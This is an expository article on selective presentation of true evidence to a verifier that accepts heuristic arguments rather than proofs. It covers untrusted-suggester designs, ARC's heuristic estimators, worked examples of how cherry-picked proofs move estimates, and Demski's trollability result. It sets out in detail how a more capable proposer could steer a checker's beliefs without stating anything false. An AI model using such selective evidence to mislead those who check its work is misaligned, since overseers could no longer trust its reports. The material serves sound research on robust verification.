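# Selective presentation of evidence to a verifier that accepts less than proof

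## What changes when a verifier accepts arguments that fall short of proof?

Selective presentation of evidence means showing someone only true things, chosen to push that person's opinion in a particular direction. Lawyers and advertisers do it routinely. It also occurs in mathematics and computer science, wherever one party searches for arguments and another judges them. The *proposer* searches and decides which of its findings to pass on. The *verifier* reads what it receives and returns a verdict, an estimate or a *credence* (a degree of belief in a statement, between 0 and 1). The proposer usually has much more computing power than the verifier, and the verifier may have no reason to trust the proposer.

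A verifier that accepts only proofs does not need to trust the proposer, because a proof settles a claim no matter who supplies it. Many useful arguments are weaker than proofs and only shift the verifier's estimate, which later arguments can shift back. A proposer who chooses which of these arguments to present can therefore partly control the final estimate without saying anything false.

### Untrusted search and trusted checking

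*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a clear example of this arrangement. The paper considers a program that can rewrite its own code and must decide which rewrites are safe. It splits the program into a "suggester", which is intelligent but not fully trusted, and a simple component that checks the suggester's work.

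The agent starts with a fallback policy, which gives a default action, such as doing nothing, for every observation it might make. When an observation comes in, the suggester returns either an error or a new action with a formal proof that the new action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback action's. The agent checks the proof and takes the new action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. So whatever the suggester's motives, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, by its own measure of expected utility, provided that the axioms behind the proofs (the standard axioms of set theory, say) lead only to true theorems. Fallenstein and Soares note that the design is very close to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

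*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies this idea to programming languages that can modify their own interpreters. A person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change, and a small mechanical "gate" acts as the verifier. In one example, the change lets a number act as a multiplication, so that the expression (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate accepts this change because a machine-checked proof establishes that existing programs keep their meaning. It rejects a change that would double every numeric result because no such proof exists.

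Mathematicians now rely on the same division of labour at a much larger scale. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's AI system Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts its length at around 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof. They did not need to judge how reliable its source was.

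### Why accept less than proof?

Demanding proof is a problem because, for many questions, nobody can supply one. Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent cannot realistically use formal logic to reason about its surroundings. They think logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code but poorly suited to the physical world. Even with source code, a proof-based agent fails on some easy cases. To approve a successor that checks proofs in the same formal theory, the agent would have to prove within that theory that the theory's theorems are true, and Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent theory of the relevant kind.

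Pure mathematics has the same difficulty. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. Roughly one in a billion integers of that size is prime, and the interval contains a trillion integers, so a sensible guess is 1000. We can be quite confident that the answer lies between 500 and 2000, but proving even that might take a brute-force computation that no one could carry out.

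The guess of 1000 rests on a *heuristic argument*, a chain of deduction that fills its gaps with default assumptions and yields a best guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked what it would take to make such arguments as precise as proofs. They started from the ordinary proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and returns true, false, or "?" if it has been given no valid proof either way. They then defined a *heuristic estimator* by analogy. It takes a statement and a set of heuristic arguments, and returns a probability for the statement. The more general version takes an expression for a number in place of the statement and returns an expected value.

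A proof verifier gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a proof, and one proof is enough. A heuristic estimator always returns a best guess, starting with a default guess before it has received any arguments. It has to combine all the arguments it receives because every heuristic argument is *defeasible*, meaning that a further valid argument could overturn it. If Alice has a reason to think a statement true and Bob has a reason to think it false, the estimator should weigh both.

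The estimator remains hypothetical. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a good one should have, and knew of no program that had them all. In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the estimator is meant to incorporate the arguments it receives rather than look for its own, so its output is only as sophisticated as those arguments. Whoever supplies the arguments therefore has a lot of influence over the estimate.

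### The presumption of independence

These arguments rely mainly on a default assumption called the *presumption of independence*. If one has estimates for two quantities and knows of no relation between them, one treats them as unrelated and estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The presumption no longer applies once someone points out a relation.

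The standard illustration is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the number 2 above it is prime with about the same probability. Treating these two events as independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both numbers are prime, and so an estimate of N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows. Treating different pairs as independent of each other as well gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes.

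The first estimate needs correcting. If x is a prime larger than 2, then x + 2 is odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. This doubles the estimate. But once x is known not to be a multiple of 3, x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Each larger prime lowers it in the same way, but by less. Together these reductions multiply the estimate by about 0.66, so all the known corrections, including the doubling, raise it by roughly 30%.

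All of these remarks are true, but a proposer who mentioned only the oddness of x would leave the verifier with double the original estimate, and one who mentioned only the cuts would leave it with about two thirds of the original. The fully corrected figure seems to agree with experimental data. As of September 2026, no one had proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. The best proved result at that time was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186 (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*).

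A new consideration can change an estimate by far more than 30%. Christiano and colleagues also run the same argument on pairs (x, x + 1). The first step is unchanged, so it again estimates N/(ln N)² prime pairs and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and the only even prime is 2, so (2, 3) is the only such pair. Once someone points this out, the probability drops from 1 to 0. The original probability accounted for chance variation in how the primes fall, but not for a consideration that nobody had yet raised.

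Estimates can also wander. For another example Christiano and colleagues take the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, which has no solution in positive whole numbers (it is a case of Fermat's last theorem), and work out what one should think without knowing the proof:

| Consideration | Probability that a solution exists |
|---|---|
| Presumption of independence alone | 2.8% |
| A direct check finds no solution with a = 6 and b no larger than a | 2.3% |
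| A solution whose terms share a factor implies a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Fourth powers, and sums of the required form, both cluster at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

The last two considerations are as correct as the two before them, but they moved the estimate away from the truth. An honest investigator would keep checking small cases, and a solution would soon look very unlikely. A proposer who wanted a high estimate could stop at the bottom row, or leave out the second and third rows.

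### Withholding and misleading

Proof rules this out because a proved statement stays proved, whatever other arguments are added (the *monotonicity of proof*). A proposer can therefore withhold a proof but cannot mislead with one. In the suggester-verifier design, if the suggester withholds a good proof, the agent misses an improvement and takes its default action. The suggester still has some influence, since it can choose which of several actions better than the default to prove things about, but it cannot make the agent do worse than the default.

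The corresponding property for estimates would be that no further valid argument moves the estimate away from the true value. Christiano and colleagues considered this condition, which they call monotonic improvement, but left it off their list because they do not expect even an ideal estimator to satisfy it. In their counterexample, A, B and C are each equal to +1 or −1, but their definitions are too complicated for the verifier to tell which. It estimates each quantity as 0, and their sum as 0. It then receives a valid proof that A = 1 and correctly raises its estimate of the sum to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has doubled from 1 to 2.

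This can happen by accident, with nobody trying to mislead. Accidents are tolerable, because on average the proofs still help. What changes the picture is a proposer who has already computed all three values and then decides what to show. There are eight possible combinations of values. If one treats them as equally likely and lets the verifier take each proof at face value, the average error can be worked out for different proposers:

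| What the proposer proves | Average distance between estimate and true sum |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| The value of A, whatever it is | 1 |
| One value from the majority | 0.5 |
| The value that differs from the other two, or nothing if all three agree | 2.25 |

Each row describes a *selection rule*, which is how the proposer decides what to show, given everything it has found. The verifier receives only valid proofs under every rule, but under the last one it does worse than if it had received no proofs.

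### Uncertainty about what is already settled

A, B and C have definite values, fixed by their definitions, and the verifier assigns probabilities to them only because it has not done the computation. This is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues gives the example of the sixth digit after the decimal point of √101. Anyone can find with a calculator that the digit is 5, but a mathematician who has not looked gives each of the ten digits the same credence, and so has an expected value of 4.5 for it.

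Researchers proposed formal systems for assigning credences of this kind well before anyone defined heuristic estimators. Christiano and colleagues point out that those systems mostly learn from experience. They learn to predict the nth case of a pattern from whether it held in the first n − 1 cases. Such a system would not automatically raise its credence in the twin prime conjecture when given the heuristic argument for it, although it might eventually learn to rely on such arguments from their track record. So the verifier that a proposer tries to steer might be an estimator that evaluates arguments, or a reasoner that updates its credences as it receives new theorems.

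A standard requirement on credences is the *martingale property*, which means that a reasoner's expected future credence equals its present credence. The same requirement applies to estimates. A reasoner who expects its estimate to rise should already have raised it. The mathematician's estimate for the digit of √101 meets this requirement. After the computation, the estimate will be one of the numbers 0 to 9, which average 4.5 under the mathematician's present credences. In the example of three signs, a verifier who knows that a proof about A is coming expects its estimate of the sum to move to +1 or −1 with equal probability, which averages to the present estimate of 0.

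That calculation assumes the choice of A had nothing to do with its value. Suppose the proposer instead looks for a variable equal to +1, proves that one value, and stays silent if there is none. Seven of the eight combinations contain such a variable. A verifier that ignores how the variable was chosen raises its estimate to 1 whenever it sees a proof, so its estimate averages 7/8, while the true sum still averages 0. Anyone who knew the selection rule could have predicted this drift, which should be impossible for a reasoner with the martingale property.

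### False evidence, faulty checking and selection

A verifier can reach a wrong answer for three reasons. First, the proposer may submit *false evidence*, such as a proof with an invalid step. Checking deals with this, and in Fallenstein and Soares's design an invalid proof triggers the fallback action. Second, the *checking may be mistaken*, because the checking program has a bug or because the axioms it relies on are inconsistent and allow a proof of anything. The usual defence is to keep the checker small and open to inspection. Third, the proposer may cherry-pick, presenting *true evidence chosen for its effect*, so that the estimate is wrong even though the evidence is true and the checking is sound. The rest of this section concerns only cherry-picking.

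When a verifier that accepts heuristic arguments goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it accepted a bad argument or saw a lopsided set of good ones. Nobody has yet written down an agreed standard for which heuristic arguments are valid, and Christiano and colleagues believed in 2022 that any fully precise estimator then available would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions. Partial computations avoid this ambiguity. A proof that A = 1, or that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, is an ordinary proof that a checker can confirm with complete confidence. It falls short only because it settles one part of a larger quantity and leaves the verifier to guess the rest.

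## How far can a choice of true computations move an estimate?

A sum is the simplest place to measure a proposer's influence, because the proposer can prove the value of one term at a time while the verifier guesses the rest. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues uses a sum of twenty digits. Take the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120, and from each take the sixth digit after the decimal point:

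| Square roots of | Sixth digits |
|---|---|
| 101 to 110 | 5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 8 |
| 111 to 120 | 3, 5, 5, 8, 5, 9, 3, 0, 2, 1 |

The digits add up to 78. A verifier that has computed none of them expects each to average 4.5, so it estimates the sum as 90.

### Steering the sum of twenty digits

Each of the proposer's arguments proves a single digit. The proof for 101 is a pair of multiplications showing that 10.049875 squared is less than 101 and 10.049876 squared is more, so the sixth decimal digit of the square root is 5. The verifier replaces its 4.5 for that digit with 5, which raises its estimate to 90.5. The next digit in the list is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. If the proofs continue in order, the estimate moves between 77 and 91 and reaches 78 with the twentieth proof. A proposer that must follow the order of the list therefore still has some influence if it can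 choose when to stop.

A proposer that can choose which digits to prove can move the estimate much further. Suppose it computes all twenty digits and proves only the nine that are 5 or more. These add up to 60, and the verifier still counts 4.5 for each of the other eleven, so its estimate is 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. If the proposer instead proves only the other eleven, which add up to 18, the estimate is 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. These are the highest and lowest estimates it can produce, because proving a digit changes the estimate by the digit minus 4.5, so the first selection includes every proof that raises the estimate and the second includes every proof that lowers it.

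Proving the two 9s and the two 8s produces most of the upward movement. It takes the estimate to 106, and the other five proofs add only 3.5 between them. Pushing the estimate down initially makes it more accurate. Proving the four zeros moves it from 90 to 72, which is closer to the truth, and the proposer has to add more proofs to make it seriously wrong.

The nine correct proofs also make the verifier more confident, even though they more than double its error. If it treats the digits as independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, a single digit has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 2.9, and the sum of twenty has one of about 12.8. The true sum was less than one standard deviation from the starting estimate. After the verifier learns the nine high digits, only eleven remain uncertain, and the standard deviation falls to about 9.5. Its estimate is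 now 109.5, which is more than three standard deviations from the true sum.

### Replacing terms and extrapolating from them

The verifier in this example uses each proof only to correct the digit that the proof is about, and leaves its guesses for the other digits alone. Christiano and colleagues (2022) call this a *deductive* update. If a term is one unit larger than expected, the sum must be too, because the term is part of the sum.

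A verifier could also treat the digits it has seen as a sample and revise its guesses for the rest. This *inductive* update is usually much larger. Christiano and colleagues imagine a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, where someone has computed a thousand randomly chosen terms and found that each equals 7. Those terms are a negligible part of the sum, but it would be reasonable to estimate the whole as 7 × 2²⁵⁶.

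Applied to the twenty digits, the two kinds of update give very different results. In the last column of this table, the verifier assumes that the digits it has not seen have the same average as those it has:

| Digits the proposer proves | Deductive estimate | Inductive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The first nine, in order | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| The nine that are 5 or more | 109.5 | 133.3 |
| The eleven that are 4 or less | 58.5 | 32.7 |
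| The two 9s only | 99 | 180 |
| All twenty | 78 | 78 |

The 78.5 in the first row is partly luck, since the remaining eleven digits add up to 49, almost exactly their expected total. Selection distorts the inductive verifier's estimate about twice as much when the proposer shows all the high digits or all the low ones. The difference is even larger when the proposer shows very few digits. Two proofs are enough to convince the inductive verifier that the sum is 180, the highest possible value.

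This is an extreme form of induction, and few people would reason this way about digits. Christiano and colleagues point out that the size of an inductive update depends on the reasoner's prior expectations and on how many examples it has already seen. If a verifier gave its initial guess of 4.5 as much weight as nine observed digits, then after seeing the nine high ones it would estimate each unseen digit at about 5.6 and the sum at 121, which is still well above the deductive figure.

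Christiano and colleagues also note that an inductive update depends on how someone chose the examples and whether they are representative, whereas a deductive update depends only on the term appearing in the sum. A deductive verifier is therefore right about every term it has seen, whatever the selection rule, and all its error comes from the terms the proposer left out. The inductive verifier makes that error and adds a second by extrapolating from the biased sample to the missing terms.

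The gap widens with the number of terms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the work on heuristic estimators. It considers the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or roughly a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. After computing the scores of m numbers, an inductive estimator divides their total by m, while a deductive estimator divides it by 2³⁰. ARC calls the deductive approach "mechanistic", and its working definition forbids assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The deductive estimator may still choose at random which numbers to examine.

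If a proposer chooses a thousand numbers that all score +1, the inductive estimate of the average is 1, which would mean that every number has an even number of prime factors. The deductive estimate is about 0.000001. To raise it to 0.01, the proposer would have to show more than ten million numbers that score +1 and none that score −1.

A verifier may still need induction. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to need both kinds of update. In their example, a mathematician checks one prime p after another beyond some point and finds that p + 2 is never prime. At some stage the mathematician should stop trusting the heuristic argument for twin primes, even without knowing what is wrong with it. But the example only works if the mathematician checks every prime in the range. Most large primes have no twin, so a proposer could supply an endless list of primes without twins, and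 it would not be evidence against the twin prime conjecture.

### Could a better estimator avoid the error?

A more sophisticated deductive estimator would also give 109.5, because the properties that Christiano and colleagues want from any good estimator determine the answer. *Linearity* means that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates of its terms. *Respect for proofs* means that the estimate for a digit must be 5 once there is a proof that the digit is 5. *Independence of irrelevant arguments* means that an argument with no bearing on a quantity leaves the estimate of that quantity unchanged. If a proof about √101 has no bearing on √102, an estimator with these properties must return 109.5 when given the nine high digits.

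Deductive and inductive verifiers differ on the third property, since an inductive verifier treats every digit as relevant to every other. A designer can also easily lose this property by accident. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes an estimator for the output of logical circuits that satisfies the other two properties. The algorithm collects the linear constraints that its estimates must meet, then looks for numbers that meet them all. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues reports that uninformative arguments shift this algorithm's estimates. A proposer might therefore be able to move an estimate without evidence that favours one side.

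A verifier given the proposer's selection rule could make a better estimate than 109.5, but a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments, with no information about how they were chosen. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues left open what an estimator should return for a sum when an argument computes all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. Perhaps it should return the total of the positive terms, or perhaps it should detect the selection.

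### How the error grows with the length of the sum

With twenty digits, the highest and lowest possible estimates are 51 apart, or about four standard deviations of the sum. The damage is much greater for longer sums. The appendix on cherry-picking in the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues considers a sum whose terms are each +1 or −1. The verifier has no reason to expect one sign over the other, knows of no relation between the terms, and can learn a term's value only by seeing it computed. Its initial estimate of the sum is 0.

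Suppose there are 10,000 terms. Each has a variance of 1, and the variances of unrelated terms add, so the sum has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100 (the square root of the variance). The true sum is usually within 200 of zero. About half the terms are +1, so a proposer who proves only those moves the estimate to about 5,000.

| Number of terms | Standard deviation of the sum | Estimate after all the +1 terms and no others |
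|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 500,000 |

The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of terms, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The proposer's selection removes this cancellation, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of terms. Christiano and colleagues give the general rule that the error can be up to ε√n, where ε is the standard deviation of the sum and n is the number of terms. For 10,000 terms this comes to 10,000, about twice the error that terms of this kind can produce.

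The proposer can do a good deal of harm long before it has shown every positive term. Proving 100 positive terms, 1% of all terms, moves the estimate by 100, which is a full standard deviation. Proving 100 terms chosen at random would typically move it by about 10. Once the verifier has seen all 5,000 positive terms, it assigns the sum of the remaining 5,000 a standard deviation of about 71. It is then confident that the full sum is close to 5,000, but the remaining terms are all −1 and the full sum is close to 0.

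More evidence eventually fixes this, because the estimate is correct and final once the verifier has seen all the terms. But Christiano and colleagues note that the estimate does not settle until the verifier has seen a large fraction of the terms, and by then the verifier has gained little by using an estimator instead of computing the sum.

The same effect appears in a sum that mathematicians care about, the total of the prime-factor scores in ARC's example. The Riemann hypothesis implies that in the long run this total grows hardly any faster than it would if the scores behaved like coin tosses. For the numbers up to 2³⁰, coin tosses would give a total around 33,000 in size, while the positive scores alone add up to more than 500 million.

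### A series that never settles

With a finite sum, the proposer at least runs out of terms. One might hope that something similar holds in general, so that enough good arguments bring the estimate to the truth and further cherry-picking cannot dislodge it. Christiano and colleagues show that this fails for some infinite sums. Their example is

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no discernible pattern, and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1.

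With random signs, the variance of X is the sum of the squares of its terms, 1/1²ˢ + 1/2²ˢ + 1/3²ˢ + ..., which is finite because the exponent 2s is greater than 1. X is therefore finite with probability 1. For s = 2/3 the variance is about 3.6, so X is usually within 4 of zero.

By contrast, the positive terms alone have an infinite expected total. About half of all the terms are positive, so this total is half of 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, which is infinite because the exponent s is less than 1. A proposer can therefore push the estimate above any number by proving only positive terms, or below any number by proving only negative ones. It can do this however many terms the verifier has already seen.

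Both halves of the argument depend on the range of s. If s were 1/2 or less, the variance would be infinite and X would have no stable value to estimate. If s were greater than 1, the sizes of the terms would have a finite total. With s = 2, for example, the terms after the first thousand add up to less than 0.001 even if they all have the same sign, so once a verifier has seen the first thousand, no selection from the later terms can move its estimate by more than that.

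This example is closely related to Riemann's rearrangement theorem. If a series converges but the sums of its positive terms and of its negative terms both diverge, reordering the terms can give it any sum. The definition of X fixes both its value and the order of its terms, and the proposer controls only the order in which the verifier learns them. That is still enough to move the verifier's estimate toward any value, if the estimate always reflects the terms seen so far.

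### A proved bound does not help

X in the last example had no upper or lower limit, but many quantities of interest do. A probability, for example, lies between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, and show that a proposer can still keep the estimate moving forever.

They take the same series with s = 2/3 and clip its running total, so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below −1 counts as −1. The new quantity is the value that the clipped total approaches in the long run. (Their formula uses the limit superior, roughly the highest level to which the total keeps returning. This gives the quantity a definite value between −1 and 1 even if the series should fail to converge.)

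Suppose the proposer proves enough negative terms to bring the total of the terms seen below −100. For the final value to be above −1, the unseen terms would have to contribute more than +99. Their variance is at most 3.6, so their standard deviation is less than 2, and 99 would be around fifty standard deviations. Christiano and colleagues put the probability that the unseen terms ever get that high at less than 1%, and the estimate at −0.99 or below. The proposer then proves positive terms until the total is above 100, and by the same reasoning the estimate rises to at least 0.99.

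If the signs behave like coin tosses, the positive terms among roughly the first 310,000 bring the total to 100. The negative terms among the first 2.4 million then take it down to −100, and the remaining positive terms among the first 8 million bring it back up to 100. Each swing takes more terms than the one before, but the proposer never runs out of them.

The bound keeps the estimate inside the interval, so the error can never exceed 2, but it does not make the estimate settle on a value. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the estimate swings between roughly 0.005 and 0.995, which for a probability means from near-certain falsehood to near-certain truth. Adding a second proposer who argues the other way does not help in general, as Christiano and colleagues show with a variant of the series.

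### Are only badly behaved quantities vulnerable?

After these examples, Christiano and colleagues write that the problem currently seems confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. They do not prove this or define "poorly behaved". In a footnote, they suggest that some counterpart of *absolute integrability* might make an estimate settle. For a series, the corresponding condition is that the absolute values of its terms have a finite sum. They do not know how to define such a condition for arbitrary quantities, and find it disappointing that a provable bound does not guarantee it.

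The twin prime estimate from the previous section suggests how the effect of selection might stay limited. Each prime p larger than 2 multiplies that estimate by 1 − 1/(p − 1)², which is 3/4 for 3, 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7. A proposer who chooses which of these corrections to present can distort the estimate early on, but the corrections shrink fast enough that their total effect is finite. Once the verifier knows about the primes up to 7, the remaining corrections together lower the estimate by only about 3.5%. A single general argument could also supply every correction at once, leaving the proposer none to withhold. An unsuspected relation between x and x + 2 could still overturn the estimate, but finding one would take a discovery in number theory, which a proposer could not make by choosing among known facts.

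Much depends on whether most quantities resemble this one. Christiano and colleagues' main goal is an estimator that meets the following condition. If an intuitively convincing informal argument supports the value μ for some quantity, there should be a formal version of the argument that, once given to the estimator, keeps the estimate close to μ whatever other arguments anyone adds. This explicitly includes arguments that an adversary has selected to mislead. How close the estimate must stay depends on the problem. One example is the probability that SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic function, produces an output of all zeros for some input. Arguments that change this probability by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking.

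If a subtler form of cherry-picking could keep the estimate of an arbitrary quantity from settling, no estimator could meet this condition. Christiano and colleagues say that this would call into question the entire project of formalising heuristic arguments. Ideally, every true statement would have a supporting argument after which no counterargument could drive its probability back to nearly zero, but they conclude from such examples that no estimator can guarantee this. They ask instead that, after any argument against a true statement, some further argument can restore a probability above zero. An estimate that swings forever meets this weaker standard.

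The evidence that ordinary quantities are safe is fairly thin. It is mainly that the known failures to settle involve specially built infinite series. The finite sums of +1 and −1 are ordinary, and whether they are safe depends on the accuracy the verifier needs. For the average of a function over 2²⁵⁶ inputs, each worth +1 or −1, even a proposer who computed 2⁸⁰ values could move a deductive estimate by no more than 2⁻¹⁷⁶. For a total of 10,000 terms that the verifier needs to within a few hundred, the proposer can ruin the estimate with a modest amount of computation.

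These calculations also cover only proposers who reveal terms one at a time. An argument about structure, such as that x + 2 is odd, affects every term at once, and nobody has shown in general how far a choice among such arguments could move an estimate. ARC's researcher expects that whenever a presumption of independence fails, some heuristic argument would correct the estimate if the estimator received it as advice. Even if that is true, a proposer who knows the correcting argument can withhold it.

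## Can a reasoner who learns only true theorems be driven to any credence?

In the sum of twenty digits, the proposer could only move the estimate between 58.5 and 109.5, because it had a fixed number of digits to reveal. There may be no such limits for reasoning about mathematics in general. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski proved that a proposer who reveals only true theorems can push a large class of reasoners as close as it likes to certainty that an unproved statement is true, or that it is false, and can switch between the two as often as it likes. Demski calls this *trolling*. The "mathematician" of the title is an idealised reasoner, and the result depends on how that reasoner updates.

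### What the theorem assumes

The reasoner has a credence in every sentence that one can write in the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is a theorem if the axioms prove it and refutable if they prove its negation. Some sentences are neither. The simplest version of the result, whose proof Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes four assumptions:

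- The credences are computable, so a program can work out the credence of any given sentence.
- The credences respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not". For instance, the credences of x and of "not x" add up to 1.
- No theorem has a credence of 0.
- On learning a theorem, the reasoner *conditions* on it. It discards the possibilities in which the theorem is false and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again.

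No program can meet the stronger requirement that its credences respect everything that follows from the axioms, so that every theorem has a credence of 1. *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper on logical uncertainty by Garrabrant and colleagues, notes that a distribution can satisfy both full coherence and Bayes' theorem only if the reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A computable reasoner never knows all of these consequences, and the proposer exploits the ones it has missed.

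### One step down and one step up

Suppose the reasoner's credence in x is 0.5 and its credence in "x and y" is 0.25. The proposer shows it a proof of "if x then y". This rules out the case where x is true and y is false, which had a credence of 0.25. The remaining cases had a total credence of 0.75, including 0.25 for the case where x and y are both true, so credence in x falls to 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds of x have halved, from 1:1 to 1:2.

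A proof of "if x then y" rules out only the cases where x is true and y is false. Whatever the reasoner's starting credence in x, the proof therefore multiplies the odds of x by the credence in y given x. If the credence in y given x is 1/2 or less, the odds fall by at least half.

To raise credence in x, the proposer applies the same step to "not x". If the reasoner's credence in y given "not x" is 1/2, a proof of "if not x then y" removes half the cases where x is false. Starting again from 0.5, credence in x rises to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, which doubles the odds of x.

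| Steps taken | Odds of x | Credence in x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 down | 1 to 2 | 0.333 |
| 3 down | 1 to 8 | 0.111 |
| 10 down | 1 to 1,024 | 0.00098 |
| 10 down, then 20 up | 1,024 to 1 | 0.99902 |

A single step of this kind can be good reasoning. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, an assumption of standard set theory. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The problem arises when a proposer can find as many such steps as it wants, all moving the reasoner's credence in the direction it chooses.

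### Steering with irrelevant facts

The statement y need not be related to x, because if y is a theorem, then "if x then y" is a theorem too, whatever x is. Facts about the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120 are enough to cause a large shift in the reasoner's credence in x.

Let x be the twin prime conjecture, and suppose the reasoner has a credence of 99.9% in it because of the heuristic argument. The reasoner has not computed any of the twenty digits, and it treats each as equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others and of the conjecture. The proposer computes them. The first is 5, so the proposer proves "if the twin prime conjecture is true, the sixth decimal digit of √101 is odd". The second is 4, so the proposer proves the corresponding statement with "even" for √102. Each proof halves the reasoner's odds for the conjecture. After all twenty proofs,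 the odds have fallen from 999:1 to about 1:1,050, and the reasoner's credence is below 0.1%.

If the proposer had revealed that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is odd, credence in the conjecture would not have changed. The proposer steers the credence by stating something weaker than what it knows. It could undo the first step by adding "if the twin prime conjecture is false, the sixth decimal digit of √101 is odd", since the two statements are together equivalent to the digit being odd. A commenter on Demski's post raised this possibility and suggested that a theorem prover that always paired its results in this way might keep the credence within a certain range, but a proposer who wants to mislead has no reason to add the second statement.

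A human mathematician would probably not be misled by this. The obvious proof of the first statement computes the digit and never uses the conjecture, so anyone who read it would learn the digit. Demski's reasoner conditions only on the statement proved, not on what it could learn from the proof. Reading the proof may not help when y really does depend on x, as in the Banach–Tarski case, because the proof can assume x and never establish y on its own.

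### Why the proposer never runs out of theorems

The theorem also covers a cleverer reasoner who already knows the digits or notices that they are irrelevant, because for any x with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, there is some theorem t whose credence given x is at most 1/2.

Suppose there were not, so that every theorem had a credence above 1/2 given x. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2 given x. One could then write a program that takes any sentence, computes its credence given x, and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence. (If the reasoner's credences can only be computed approximately, a cutoff slightly above 1/2 gives the same contradiction.)

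No such program can exist if the axioms are consistent. Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence D which states that the program answers "no" to D. If the program answers "no", then D is true, and a step-by-step record of the program's run proves it. So D is a theorem, and the program should have answered "yes". If the program answers "yes", then D is false and the record of that run refutes it, so the program should have answered "no".

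A program that separates theorems from refutable sentences has to halt on every input, as a commenter points out on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result. Searching for a proof of the sentence and a proof of its negation at the same time doesn't meet this requirement, because the search never ends for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable. A computable reasoner, by contrast, has a credence for those sentences too.

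The proposer can therefore list theorems one by one and compute the reasoner's credence in each given x, and it will eventually find a theorem t for which that credence is at or below 1/2. It then proves "if x then t". The updated reasoner still satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so the proposer can repeat the step. It can also combine ten steps into one theorem, "if x then t₁ and t₂ and ... and t₁₀", which cuts the odds of x by a factor of at least 1,024.

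The result covers statements that mathematicians will eventually settle as well as those that the axioms leave open. A proof or refutation of x permanently fixes the reasoner's credence in x at 1 or 0, but until then the reasoner can be arbitrarily confident of the wrong answer. For example, the claim that the twenty digits add up to more than 90 is false, and a verifier could find this out with a short computation. A reasoner of this type that has not done the computation can still be driven to 99.9% confidence in the claim without seeing any of the digits.

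### Conditioning on provability instead

Demski originally aimed the result at a more specific proposal, set out in an earlier post on *naturalistic logical updates*. In that proposal, when someone proves t, the reasoner conditions on the fact that t is provable instead of on t itself. Its credences respect *GLS*, a logic for reasoning about provability in which whatever is provable is true. A program can achieve this, unlike full coherence with Peano arithmetic, because a procedure exists for deciding what follows from what in GLS. Demski wanted the reasoner to respond to a new proof in a way that its earlier self would have endorsed.

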